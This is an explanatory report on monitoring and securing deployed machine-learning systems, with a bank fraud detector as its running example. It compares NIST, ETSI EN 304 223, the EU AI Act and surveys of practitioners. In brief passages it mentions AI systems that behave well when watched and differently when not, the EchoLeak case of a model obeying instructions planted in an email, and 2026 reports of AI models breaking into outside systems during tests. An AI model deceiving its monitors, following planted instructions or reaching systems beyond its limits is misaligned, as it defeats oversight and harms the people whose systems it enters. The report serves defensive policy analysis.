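Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work with machine learning, and 77% said they monitor their systems in production. Automated monitoring was the most common method (47% of all respondents), while 19% monitored by hand and 9% relied on user feedback.

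Most participants weren't mainly worried about attackers. Seventy percent had seen problems in a live system. Of these problems, 38% concerned the quality of the model's outputs, 25% slow responses, and 11% security or privacy violations such as poisoned data, leaks and stolen models. These figures cover only the problems people noticed, and a successful poisoning attack could easily be mistaken for poor output.

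About three quarters of people who monitored their systems reported having seen a problem, compared with roughly half of those who didn't. This may be because monitoring reveals problems that others miss, or because people start monitoring after something goes wrong.

Finding and fixing a problem took one or two days for 44% of respondents and three days or more for about 40%. That may be fast enough for drift, but the attacker behind one of the malicious LiteLLM releases tried stolen credentials within hours. Respondents also complained of false alarms, extra work and tools that were hard to set up.

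The 77% figure probably overstates how common monitoring is. Naveed and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and a paid survey site, and more than a third lived in Pakistan. They also cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in production aren't monitored at all. Both results can be true, because someone who monitors one important model and ignores four others still counts as a practitioner who monitors.

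### What NIST heard

In March 2026, NIST published a report on the difficulties of monitoring AI after release, known as AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on 87 papers. They sorted what they heard and read into six kinds of monitoring:

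- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operations: is the service reliable?
- Human factors: how do people interact with the system, and are its outputs clear and of high quality?
- Security: is the system open to attack or misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow laws and rules?
- Large-scale impacts: does it benefit people more widely?

Rao and colleagues found that security made up a larger share of the monitoring literature they reviewed than of practitioners' remarks, while practitioners talked more about human factors. This doesn't fit well with the idea that academics neglect monitoring and leave it to industry. But the sample can't show what share of security research deals with monitoring, because they looked specifically for papers about monitoring, starting with a few their own experts had chosen and adding others that workshop participants suggested. The comparison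 is also rough, because it compares counts of papers with counts of individual remarks.

The only security-specific barrier the report lists is the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour, in which an AI system behaves well when watched and differently when it isn't. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, describes methods for detecting such behaviour as underexplored.

Security monitoring has more than one problem, but the report lists many of the others, such as the reporting of flaws and incidents, among the difficulties that affect every kind of monitoring. Some of these would help an attacker. Participants said that it was hard to keep logs across systems spread over many machines, that they lacked trained staff, and that it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found something odd.

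Still, the security section is about an AI system that deceives its monitor, not an outsider who does so, and it doesn't discuss faked drift, poisoned feedback or altered logs. Researchers have studied faked drift and poisoned feedback, as the experiments above show, but mostly with public datasets and simulated users. The claim that academics overlook monitoring is therefore too broad if it means they never study it, but it holds up better for attacks on the monitoring of real systems.

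### Where to report an AI incident

When a monitor does detect a problem, staff have to decide whom to tell. One workshop participant asked where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security vulnerability, and said the answer was "unclear still".

The distinction is hard to make in practice. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, relied on both a model that followed instructions in an email and ordinary software that loaded an image from an outside address. EchoLeak was listed in the usual vulnerability databases. If users' upvotes taught a chatbot to write insecure code, there might be no faulty line of software or affected version number to report.

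Public databases of AI incidents exist, but Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each uses its own criteria and that experts disagree on what counts as an "AI incident". Other work they cite notes that there is no central body to receive reports. Participants complained that the collection of incidents depends heavily on news coverage. News outlets are more likely to report on a chatbot that insults a customer than on a fraud detector that has slowly learned to approve one gang's payments.

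Even a company that wants to report an incident may be unable to share its evidence, because activity logs may contain personal data that it can't legally pass on without consent.

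## Which bodies have written guidance, and what does it require at each stage?

A bank that wants to protect its fraud detector at every stage can consult many guidance documents. The Belfast review found 92 from companies, standards bodies and governments up to the end of 2023, and other bodies have published many more since. The documents differ in which stages they cover and in the consequences for a bank that ignores them.

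Guidance is advice, usually from a government agency or a company, and normally nobody checks whether readers follow it. A technical standard is agreed on by a standards body and contains numbered requirements that an auditor can check. Standards are usually voluntary too, though a customer can write one into a contract and a law can refer to one. A catalogue of attacks describes what attackers do and sets no requirements. Only a law binds a company without its agreement.

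In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. DSIT uses both words in the UK code of practice, but defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code". A bank can therefore ignore a "shall" without breaking the law, but it can't then claim to follow the code.

### From guidelines to a European Standard

The UK code belongs to a line of documents that began in November 2023 with *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US agency CISA led 23 agencies from 18 countries in publishing the guidelines, and AI companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed. The 17 headings are spread almost evenly over the lifecycle, with four each for design, development, and operation and maintenance, and five for deployment.

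The guidelines describe a well-run organisation instead of setting rules. A typical passage reads "you apply appropriate checks and sanitisation of data and inputs". Engineers can learn from this, but an auditor would struggle to decide whether a bank's checks were "appropriate".

DSIT then turned the advice into numbered provisions. It consulted on a draft from May to August 2024, and 80% of respondents supported its plan to publish a code and base a global standard on it. Support for the 12 draft principles ranged from 83% to 90%, but respondents also wanted more detail on how to carry them out, according to the UK government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. These figures come from people who chose to respond, so they don't show how many companies would follow the code.

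The UK government's final code, published on 31 January 2025, has 13 principles. Its accompanying web page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), credits the implementation guide to John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who also co-leads a well-known list of risks for language models. The guide's solutions are examples, and organisations can meet the provisions in other ways.

DSIT had always meant to submit the code to ETSI, one of three standards bodies that the EU officially recognises. In April 2025, ETSI published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223. A technical specification needs approval only within ETSI, whereas a European Standard goes to national standards bodies across Europe for comment and approval. That process ran from September to December 2025 and produced EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National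 bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

The standard did not become law when it was adopted. Estonia's version, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry lists "None" under directives or regulations.

The text barely changed along the way. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported 13 principles and 72 separate items in the technical specification, the same numbers as in the European Standard, and most of the wording matches the UK code. The last two steps therefore added authority more than content. The UK government promised to update its code to match ETSI's text. Its web page still showed no update in May 2026, but a company that followed the old version would miss very little.

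### What EN 304 223 contains

The table lists the 13 principles and the number of requirements and recommendations under each. It counts each provision by its main verb, because a few contain both "shall" and "should".

| Phase | Principle | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as function and performance | 8 | 1 |
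| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
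| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 49 | 23 |

Development has 31 provisions, design 26, maintenance 8, deployment 5 and end of life 2. Design and development together account for 79% of the total. Maintenance is the only phase with more recommendations than requirements.

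This looks like the imbalance that the Belfast team found in academic research, but some of it comes from how ETSI sorted the provisions. At least six of the development provisions concern a system in use. They cover limits on API access, a vulnerability reporting policy, incident and recovery plans, disaster recovery, restoring a known good state, and notice to users before a model changes. A design provision also recommends continuous infrastructure monitoring. Moving all seven to deployment and maintenance would raise the combined share of those phases from 18% to 28%.

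NCSC and CISA put infrastructure and incident plans under deployment, which is partly why their guidelines look more balanced. But some of their advice on running a system is missing from the ETSI standard. They recommended automatic updates by default and input monitoring, which could include explicit detection of adversarial inputs. They also told organisations to treat logs as sensitive and protect them from theft, tampering and loss. The ETSI standard has no provision specifically on protecting logs, although its general requirement to secure assets could cover them.

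ETSI lists related documents under most of its 13 principles. The AI Exchange, an online guide from the non-profit OWASP, appears under ten, the 2023 guidelines under seven, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks under one. ETSI lists nine documents under the principle on monitoring, but none under those on deployment and end of life. Under the principle on updates, it lists only guidance from Britain's data protection regulator.

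None of the 25 documents in the standard's reference list is an academic paper, though academic findings reach the standard indirectly through NIST's taxonomy. ETSI says its pointers to other work aren't exhaustive. The 2023 guidelines cite a few papers directly, including the study of model extraction by Tramèr and colleagues.

### The deployment provisions, applied to the fraud detector

If the bank built its own fraud detector and offers it to shops through an API, the bank has the duties of both Developer and System Operator. Its end-users are the shops and its own fraud analysts.

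The first deployment provision requires the bank to tell end-users where and how it will use, access and store their data. If it retrains the detector on the shops' payments, it has to tell the shops. The second provision requires accessible guidance on using, managing, integrating and configuring the system, so a shop should learn how to send a payment and what a score of 0.7 means.

The third requires this guidance to include the system's limitations and how it is likely to fail. The bank might warn that the detector blocks too many honest payments in the week before Christmas. The fourth requires the bank to tell end-users about security updates and explain them clearly. That could help a gang that runs a shop, because the gang would learn about each new defence too. ETSI doesn't say how much detail an explanation needs, so the bank could probably announce a change without describing it.

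The fifth is the only recommendation. The bank should support end-users and "affected entities" during and after an incident, and agree the process with end-users in their contracts.

All five provisions are about communicating with and supporting people. None covers guarding the server or stopping attackers from evading or copying the model, so the bank has to look for those subjects in other phases. A design provision requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, and a development provision requires controls against attacks through an API, such as query rate limits. *Polish presidency AI workshop* (Cadzow, 2025) also lists companion documents from ETSI, including one on securing the platform that hosts an AI system.

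The standard defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their outputs. A cardholder whose payment the bank wrongly blocks is directly affected but arguably doesn't use the detector, so the cardholder seems to be neither a user nor an affected entity. DSIT's code has the same definition. The wording is probably a drafting error, though national bodies across Europe approved it.

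### The maintenance provisions

At the maintenance stage, developers must provide security updates where possible and notify operators, who must deliver the updates to end-users. The next provision requires a contingency plan for risks that an update can't fix. The bank needs one because it can't repair a backdoored model as quickly as a faulty line of code. Its plan might be to go back to an older model or send more payments to human analysts.

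ETSI then recommends that developers treat a major update like a new version and test its security again, but it doesn't define "major". A bank that retrains every week could regard each update as minor and never repeat the tests, even though an attacker can poison the model gradually through small updates. A development provision partly closes this gap by requiring organisations to check and clean their data again whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. But those checks may miss poisoned payments that look ordinary individually.

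The last provision on updates recommends that developers help operators evaluate changes, for example by offering preview access. A shop could then find out, before the bank switches over, whether a new detector would block more of its customers.

The other four provisions concern monitoring. Operators must log system and user actions, which for the bank means recording payments, scores and staff actions. They should also analyse the logs for anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour, including the effects of drift or poisoning. Developers and operators should monitor a system's internal states where this could help with security. This might be useful for a large neural network, but a logistic regression has few internal states to monitor. Developers and operators should also monitor performance over time for sudden or gradual changes.

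Only the logging provision is a "shall", so a bank could meet every requirement under principle 12 by recording all its payments and never reading the records. If it did follow the recommendations, it would still have to choose its own thresholds and reference periods, and the earlier example of the gang's shop showed how much depends on those choices.

ETSI may have good reasons for this flexibility, since a baseline standard has to suit a small law firm as well as a bank, and a threshold that works for card payments would not make sense for a chatbot. ETSI leaves practical examples to its implementation guide, including a fraud detection system at a mid-sized software company, according to its *A world first* (2026).

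When the bank retires the detector, the two remaining provisions require it to involve whoever controls the data and to dispose of data and models securely. Leaving a forgotten model file on the old backup drive would break the disposal requirement.

### What other bodies add

Many other documents help with one or two stages and leave the rest to someone else.

At the design stage, the bank needs descriptions of attacks to build a threat model. Several bodies publish guidance that can help, none of it legally binding. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. NIST published a new edition in March 2025, but EN 304 223 still refers to the 2023 one. MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue that *Towards Secure MLOps* uses for its examples, adds case studies and a list of countermeasures. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a shorter introduction,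 *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell*. OWASP publishes the AI Exchange and a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, with prompt injection first in the 2025 edition.

For development, NIST published a profile in July 2024 that adds AI practices to its general framework for secure software. It covers data sourcing, training, evaluation and the integration of models into other software, but explicitly excludes deployment and operation. In May 2025, US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued advice on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. It addresses risks from the data supply chain, maliciously altered data and drift, and its recommendations include tracking where data comes from and signing it digitally. The advice therefore applies to retraining as well as initial training.

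In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US and four allied countries published the most practical advice on deployment. It is for organisations that run AI systems someone else built, and it recommends isolating the system, checking the model before use, securing exposed APIs, protecting the weights and monitoring behaviour. This advice addresses the attacks on serving software described earlier much more directly than ETSI's five deployment provisions do. An analysis published by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, recommends a dedicated risk analysis for each deployment.

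NIST has also been working on "control overlays", which select and adapt security measures from its catalogue for particular uses of AI. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for five uses, including one for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models, which would suit the fraud detector. Companies can ignore overlays, but US federal agencies already have to use the underlying catalogue, so an overlay could influence them more than ordinary advice would.

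For monitoring, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, recommends continuous risk management and regular measurement of threats such as poisoning, alongside an organisation's ordinary security work. One of the six elements of Google's Secure AI Framework, introduced in 2023, extends a company's existing detection and response to cover AI. NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring deployed systems describes difficulties but sets no requirements.

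ETSI's newer specification, TS 104 008, covers systems that change after release. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) argued that a one-time audit is no longer enough for a system that retrains, and proposed automated, continuous assessment instead. This would suit the bank's weekly updates better than a yearly audit. But an automated assessment relies on the system's own records, so someone who can alter the logs may also be able to distort its results.

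The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems throughout the lifecycle. It became a draft international standard in 2025. Because it contains guidance and not requirements, a company couldn't be certified against it, whereas it can be against ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security. ENISA argues that because AI is essentially software, general standards like ISO/IEC 27001 can reduce some AI risks if someone explains how to apply them. It accepts that this approach has limits, because the right measures depend on the system and researchers are still working on some of them.

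BSI's AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue sets criteria that auditors can use to evaluate the security of an AI cloud service across its lifecycle. A bank that rents its detector could ask the supplier for an audit against these criteria instead of inspecting the supplier's pipeline itself.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its strictest security rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These are mostly systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and safety-related AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by laws listed in Annex I.

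The European Commission's *Article 15* page contains the main security duty. High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

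These named threats resemble the attacks that academics study. The article doesn't name open dashboards, stolen release tokens or altered logs, although the general duty on vulnerabilities could cover them. It doesn't define an "appropriate" level of security. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. found shortcomings in Article 15 and in the equivalent rules for general-purpose models, and tried to connect the legal terms with those that machine-learning researchers use.

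For monitoring, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written plan, actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and check that it still complies with the Act. That check should include security, since Article 15 is one of the rules it covers. Unlike principle 12 of EN 304 223, Article 72 requires the provider to analyse the data as well as collect it.

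But the EU has postponed most of these duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, moved the start date for high-risk systems under Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those under Annex I have until 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

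Article 72 is in a different chapter and wasn't postponed. But the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, along with the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor, so the article seems to have little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which would leave providers three months to use them.

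If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant start date, the duties apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Retraining the same model on new data may not count as a design change, so a system could be retrained for years without becoming subject to the rules.

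These duties would not apply to the bank's fraud detector, even if it ran on the same server as the loan-scoring model, which Articles 15 and 72 would cover. Annex III covers systems that judge people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud, according to slides from the Bank of Finland. Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that fraud detection must be the system's main purpose. A separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, does require EU banks to manage the risks of all their computer systems.

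Following EN 304 223 won't necessarily satisfy the AI Act either. Under the Act, companies are presumed to comply if they follow officially recognised "harmonised" standards. A joint committee of the other two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for developing the standards that will support the Act. ETSI says it has mapped the requirements in EN 304 223 to the Act, and presents the standard as a way to help companies that have to comply.

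Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, including protecting the model and the infrastructure it runs on. These duties already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

### Research and testing before release

Both the UK code and ETSI's EN 304 223 exclude research, in nearly the same words. ETSI says its standard isn't designed for academics who create and test AI systems "only for research purposes" and don't intend to deploy them. This is reasonable for a student's experiment with a public dataset, because the experiment has no users to protect.

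A university that publishes a trained model on a public hub is harder to classify, because it won't deploy the model but others may. The standard mostly makes whoever uses the model responsible. If the bank builds its detector on the university's model, it must assess the risks, run its own evaluations and, if the model is poorly documented or secured, document its reasons for using it.

The AI Act has two exemptions for research and development. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) is broader, excluding "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The exemptions exist because, according to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research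 and development.

The second exemption became controversial after AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 14 October 2026) reported on the EU's response, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 17 October 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. Some argue that the exemption means the Act does not cover such testing. If they are right, a company could have a serious accident while testing a model and have no duties under the Act until it released the model.

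The wording supports this argument when a company tests an unreleased model in a closed environment. But the exemption ends once a company puts a model on the market or into service, so it may not cover later tests of a model that customers can already buy. A company may also have put an unreleased system into service by using it for its own work in the EU. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing "in real world conditions", and it is unclear whether that includes a test that was meant to be a simulation but reached real systems by mistake. Companies must still obey other laws while they test, including those against unauthorised access to computers.

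The Commission hasn't settled the question. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

EN 304 223, a voluntary standard, covers company testing that the binding law may not. It excludes academics whose systems will never be deployed, so a company testing a future product is within its scope. To comply, the company must keep development in dedicated environments and use technical controls to separate them from other systems.

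### Bodies, stages and legal force

| Body and document | Main stages | Type | Legal force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA, guidelines (2023) | Design to monitoring | Guidance | None |
| DSIT, code of practice (2025) | Design to end of life | Guidance with numbered provisions | Voluntary |
| ETSI, TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 (2025) | Design to end of life, mostly design and development | Technical standard | Voluntary |
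| ETSI, TS 104 008 (2026) | Monitoring and retraining | Technical standard | Voluntary |
| NIST, taxonomy (2025) | Training and inference | Catalogue of attacks and defences | None |
| NIST, secure-development profile (2024) | Development | Guidance | Voluntary |
| NIST, control overlays (proposed 2025) | Depends on the use | Guidance | Voluntary for companies |
| US and allied agencies, deployment advice (2024) | Deployment and monitoring | Guidance | None |
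| US and allied agencies, data security advice (2025) | Every stage that uses data | Guidance | None |
| ISO and IEC, 27090 (draft in 2025) | Whole lifecycle | Standard containing guidance | Voluntary |
| ENISA, framework (2023) | Whole lifecycle | Guidance | None |
| BSI, introduction to attacks (2023) | Design | Guidance | None |
| BSI, cloud criteria | Whole lifecycle | Audit criteria | Voluntary |
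| OWASP, AI Exchange and top ten risks | Whole lifecycle | Guidance and catalogue | None |
| MITRE, ATLAS | Whole lifecycle | Catalogue of attacks and defences | None |
| Google, Secure AI Framework (2023) | Whole lifecycle | Company guidance | None |
| EU, AI Act, Article 15 | Whole lifecycle of high-risk systems | Law | Binding from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| EU, AI Act, Article 72 | Monitoring of high-risk systems | Law | In force, but with little practical effect before December 2027 |

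## Is there evidence that the guidance works?

Guidance can protect the bank's fraud detector only if the bank follows it, the recommended measures stop attacks, and those measures cover the attacks that occur. The evidence on all three conditions is limited, and it is weakest on whether the measures stop attacks.

### Do companies follow it?

The best recent figures on adoption come from DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which Ipsos questioned a representative sample of UK organisations between August and December 2025. In the survey, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% (about 7% of all businesses) had security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI. According to a summary by Alston Privacy, a third of the same group had no plans to introduce any.

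The 24% figure is hard to interpret because the group includes businesses that were only considering AI and may have had nothing to protect yet. A "practice" could also be anything from a full security programme to a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot, so the figure doesn't show how many companies follow any particular document.

Few businesses seem to know the official guidance. Only 1% named the NCSC as a source of advice. When prompted, 22% recognised the government's code of practice for software security and 17% recognised Cyber Essentials, its certification scheme for basic security. The survey's summary gives awareness figures for five government initiatives, but not for the AI code.

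But companies can follow guidance without knowing it exists. In the same survey, 24% of businesses reported having technical controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers, while only 17% had heard of the scheme and 5% held a certificate. The bank might also meet many of ETSI's provisions because its ordinary security policies already require them.

Many businesses do not take those ordinary precautions. Only 47% used two-factor authentication, and 30% monitored their users. Just 15% reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, although 48% of large businesses did. The attacks on PyTorch and LiteLLM users both came through software from suppliers.

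No public survey appears to measure how many companies follow EN 304 223, which became a European Standard only in December 2025. Audits may eventually provide figures, because ETSI has a companion specification, TS 104 216, for checking whether a system conforms. Such an audit can show that a company met the standard's requirements, but not that meeting them stopped an attack.

### Do the measures stop attacks?

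A 2024 study by Garraghan looked for evidence that the guidance works. It collected 67 publications from universities, companies, governments and joint initiatives, and extracted 45 different recommendations. It left out formal standards because many were unfinished or behind paywalls. Of the recommendations, 27 are technical, such as cleaning the training data, and 18 are organisational, such as training staff.

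Researchers had tested most of the technical measures only in laboratories. Garraghan also found little testing of the fixes proposed in reports of attacks on production systems.

| Evidence for the proposed fix | Share |
|---|---|
| Someone compared ways to detect or fix the problem | 7% |
| Inferred from academic work on similar models | 26% |
| No supporting evidence | 27% |
| No fix reported | 40% |

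Garraghan names two cases in which someone had examined a fix. One was the malicious PyTorch dependency, where the fix was to make sure users installed the right package. The other was an attack on an antivirus program, where defenders tried to detect altered files. Where a report gave no fix, Garraghan assumed the company had probably made one privately.

Agreement between guidance documents is weaker evidence than it seems. Garraghan found that the recommendations from OWASP, MITRE, the NCSC, NIST and Google overlapped considerably and in several cases cited one another. If five documents recommend a measure because of the same laboratory experiment, only one experiment supports it.

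The later European Standard from ETSI continued the pattern. At least 17 of the 25 documents in its reference list come from organisations whose publications Garraghan had also used, and several are the same documents. Some overlap is to be expected, since these bodies set out to collect good practice and their experts work together. But the overlap means that the standard added little new evidence.

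Some recommendations had already done badly in tests. Garraghan's list includes defensive distillation, in which engineers train a second model on the first model's softened outputs to make it less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Garraghan acknowledges that a 2016 paper found weaknesses in this method. The list also includes gradient masking, the kind of defence that researchers had mostly defeated in the 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

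Other measures don't fit the attack they are supposed to stop. Garraghan found that OWASP and MITRE recommended general controls for model extraction, including at least 16 measures for governance and for limiting data. Encrypting the detector's parameters on the bank's server, for example, wouldn't stop an attacker who copies the detector with the algebra described earlier, because that attacker needs only the readable scores the detector has to return to shops.

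Garraghan also found that the documents explained what to do more often than how to do it, and rarely discussed which tools to use. As a result, Garraghan expected companies to buy more AI security products. That prediction deserves some caution because Garraghan runs Mindgard, which sells them, but the point about missing instructions is easy to check. For example, several documents recommend limiting the number of queries, but the right limit depends on the model. A limit of 1,000 queries per user would stop the attack that needed 5,410 queries on a small neural network, but not the one that needed 41 on a logistic regression.

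Martinez del Rincon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the Belfast review, using a different set of documents. They found that guidance from companies, governments and standards bodies rested mostly on literature reviews, expert opinion and other non-empirical analysis. They called for researchers to test the proposed frameworks empirically, and for standards bodies to keep updating their standards as defences improve. They also predicted that most existing defences would work less well once millions of people used the systems.

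### What counts as validation

*Towards Secure MLOps* lists 35 defences in a table and gives an example under the heading "empirical validation" for all but one of them. Many of these examples show only that a company sells, uses or describes the defence. The example for cleaning training data is an Amazon web page that explains what data cleansing is, and the one for software updates is Apple's programme for paying people who find security flaws.

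The survey's text cites some measurements, but they vary greatly in quality. In a study of 100 Indonesian companies that had carried out IT audits, 85% reported a lower risk of data breaches. A company can't easily observe its own risk, so this figure may mostly reflect how managers felt after the audit. Another study combined records from AI systems with data about the machines they ran on and improved the accuracy of anomaly detection by 35%. That result came from a test environment, and more accurate anomaly detection won't necessarily catch an attacker who tries to avoid causing anomalies.

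The survey concludes that current defences are "fragmented and often reactive", and that researchers don't yet understand the way many of them work together in complex systems.

### Do the defences work together?

Guidance usually lists defences one by one, but the bank would need several at once. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to test combinations automatically. They started by trying to run each of 35 published defences.

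Of the 35 defences on the original list, 11 had no public code. The researchers dropped four more because they were designed for data in tables, while the experiments used images. Six of the remaining 20 had bugs that the researchers couldn't fix, which left 14 working defences, or 40% of the list. A company that reads "use adversarial training" and picks a method from the literature could easily have the same trouble.

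The researchers put 11 defences into their system and tested more than 700 combinations on a small image classifier. They measured how well each defence did its own job with and without the others, and treated a change of more than 2% as interference. The results often depended on when engineers applied a defence.

| Defences combined | Arrangement that caused a conflict | Arrangement that didn't |
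|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and protection against poisoned data | Repairing the model after training | Removing suspicious data before training (both defences improved) |
| A watermark and protection against poisoned data | Repairing the model after training | Removing suspicious data before training |
| Resistance to evasion and fingerprinting | Adversarial training | Making the model more resistant after training |

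(A watermark is a hidden mark that lets owners prove a model is theirs. Fingerprinting serves the same purpose but relies on the model's natural quirks.)

The order of defences within a stage could matter too. Adding a watermark and removing suspicious data worked equally well in either order, but when the researchers added a third defence later, removing the suspicious data first worked better. This is plausible because a watermark can consist of unusual training examples, which a cleaning tool might mistake for poisoned data.

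Sharma and colleagues report that defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations. They count improvements as interference too, so this figure overstates the conflicts. They suggest that defences applied later may be easier to combine. If so, a bank that buys a finished model and adds its own protections might have fewer conflicts than the company that trained it.

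For 13 of the 15 pairs of defences that earlier papers had covered, the results agreed with at least one of those papers. But the experiments used only one type of model and one dataset, so they can't show which defences would conflict in a fraud detector, which uses the kind of data the experiments excluded. They also didn't include logging, access controls or other protections for the software around a model. They do show that defences which work separately may not work together, so the bank should test the combination it plans to use.

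### Does the guidance cover the attacks that occur?

*Towards Secure MLOps* lists 35 defences, spread fairly evenly across the lifecycle: 12 for design and setup, 10 for model development and 13 for operations. The survey groups attacks and defences by stage, but its tables don't match each attack with the defences that would stop it, so a stage could have many defences and still have none against a common attack.

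Garraghan's 27 technical measures are less evenly spread, with 3 for design, 13 for development, 4 for deployment and 7 for operation and maintenance. Most of the last seven filter, limit or disguise a model's inputs or outputs. The organisational measures include logging, but none of the 45 recommendations specifically covers protecting the logs.

Different kinds of guidance have gaps at different stages. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) reviewed frameworks for AI ethics and governance and found them more specific about deployment than about collecting data and training the original model. EN 304 223 has the opposite emphasis. Ethics frameworks may focus on deployment because that is when a system starts to affect people.

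Counting provisions also can't show whether they would stop a real attack, so it helps to check them against one. The ShadowRay attackers got in through Ray dashboards that had no login and were open to the internet. The relevant principle in EN 304 223 is principle 6, "Secure the infrastructure", which ETSI puts under development, because the only deployment principle is about communicating with users. Principle 6 requires developers and operators to evaluate their access controls and find appropriate measures to protect APIs, models, data and pipelines.

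An operator that did this thoroughly would have closed the dashboard or put a login in front of it, and the attack would have failed. But being that thorough would have been hard, because even industry experts hadn't known that the dashboard accepted jobs. A bank could have reviewed every login it knew about without noticing that Ray's dashboard had none.

The other principles would have helped less. The duty to install security updates would not have helped while Ray had no update that added a login. The required logs might have revealed the intruders, but only after the break-in and only if somebody read them. Safer default settings in Ray would have protected even operators who had never heard of the standard. But ETSI's duties fall mainly on those who build and run AI systems, and a company that supplies a general framework may not count as either.

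The standard covers the cause of ShadowRay, but only in general terms. The deployment advice from the US National Security Agency and its partners is more direct. Neither document names Ray, but a standard can't reasonably be expected to list every product with a dangerous default.

This test is also easy for the standard to pass, because anyone who knows how an attack happened can find a broad provision that would have prevented it. "Secure the infrastructure" covers almost any break-in to a server. A harder test would be to give an assessor a cluster with an open dashboard, without mentioning ShadowRay, and see whether the standard led them to find the problem.

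Different assessors might well disagree. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) criticises NIST's general framework for managing AI risks and the NCSC's principles for machine learning because both set expectations without defining how to turn evidence about a system into a result that another assessor could reproduce. This criticism also helps the paper make the case for its own solution, a set of automated rules. Such rules would make assessments more consistent, but they would still miss an open dashboard if nobody had written a rule for it.

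### The case for following it anyway

Much of the guidance is ordinary security practice with its own track record, so the lack of trials is a weak reason to ignore it. *Towards Secure MLOps* marks 15 of its 35 defences as traditional IT measures. Garraghan describes many of the 45 recommendations the same way, and adds that AI is still software and data running on computer hardware.

Some of these measures have strong evidence behind them. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites a large study of Microsoft Azure users, which found that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of a compromised account by 99.22%. The bank doesn't need a separate trial to justify using multi-factor authentication for the people who can replace its fraud detector.

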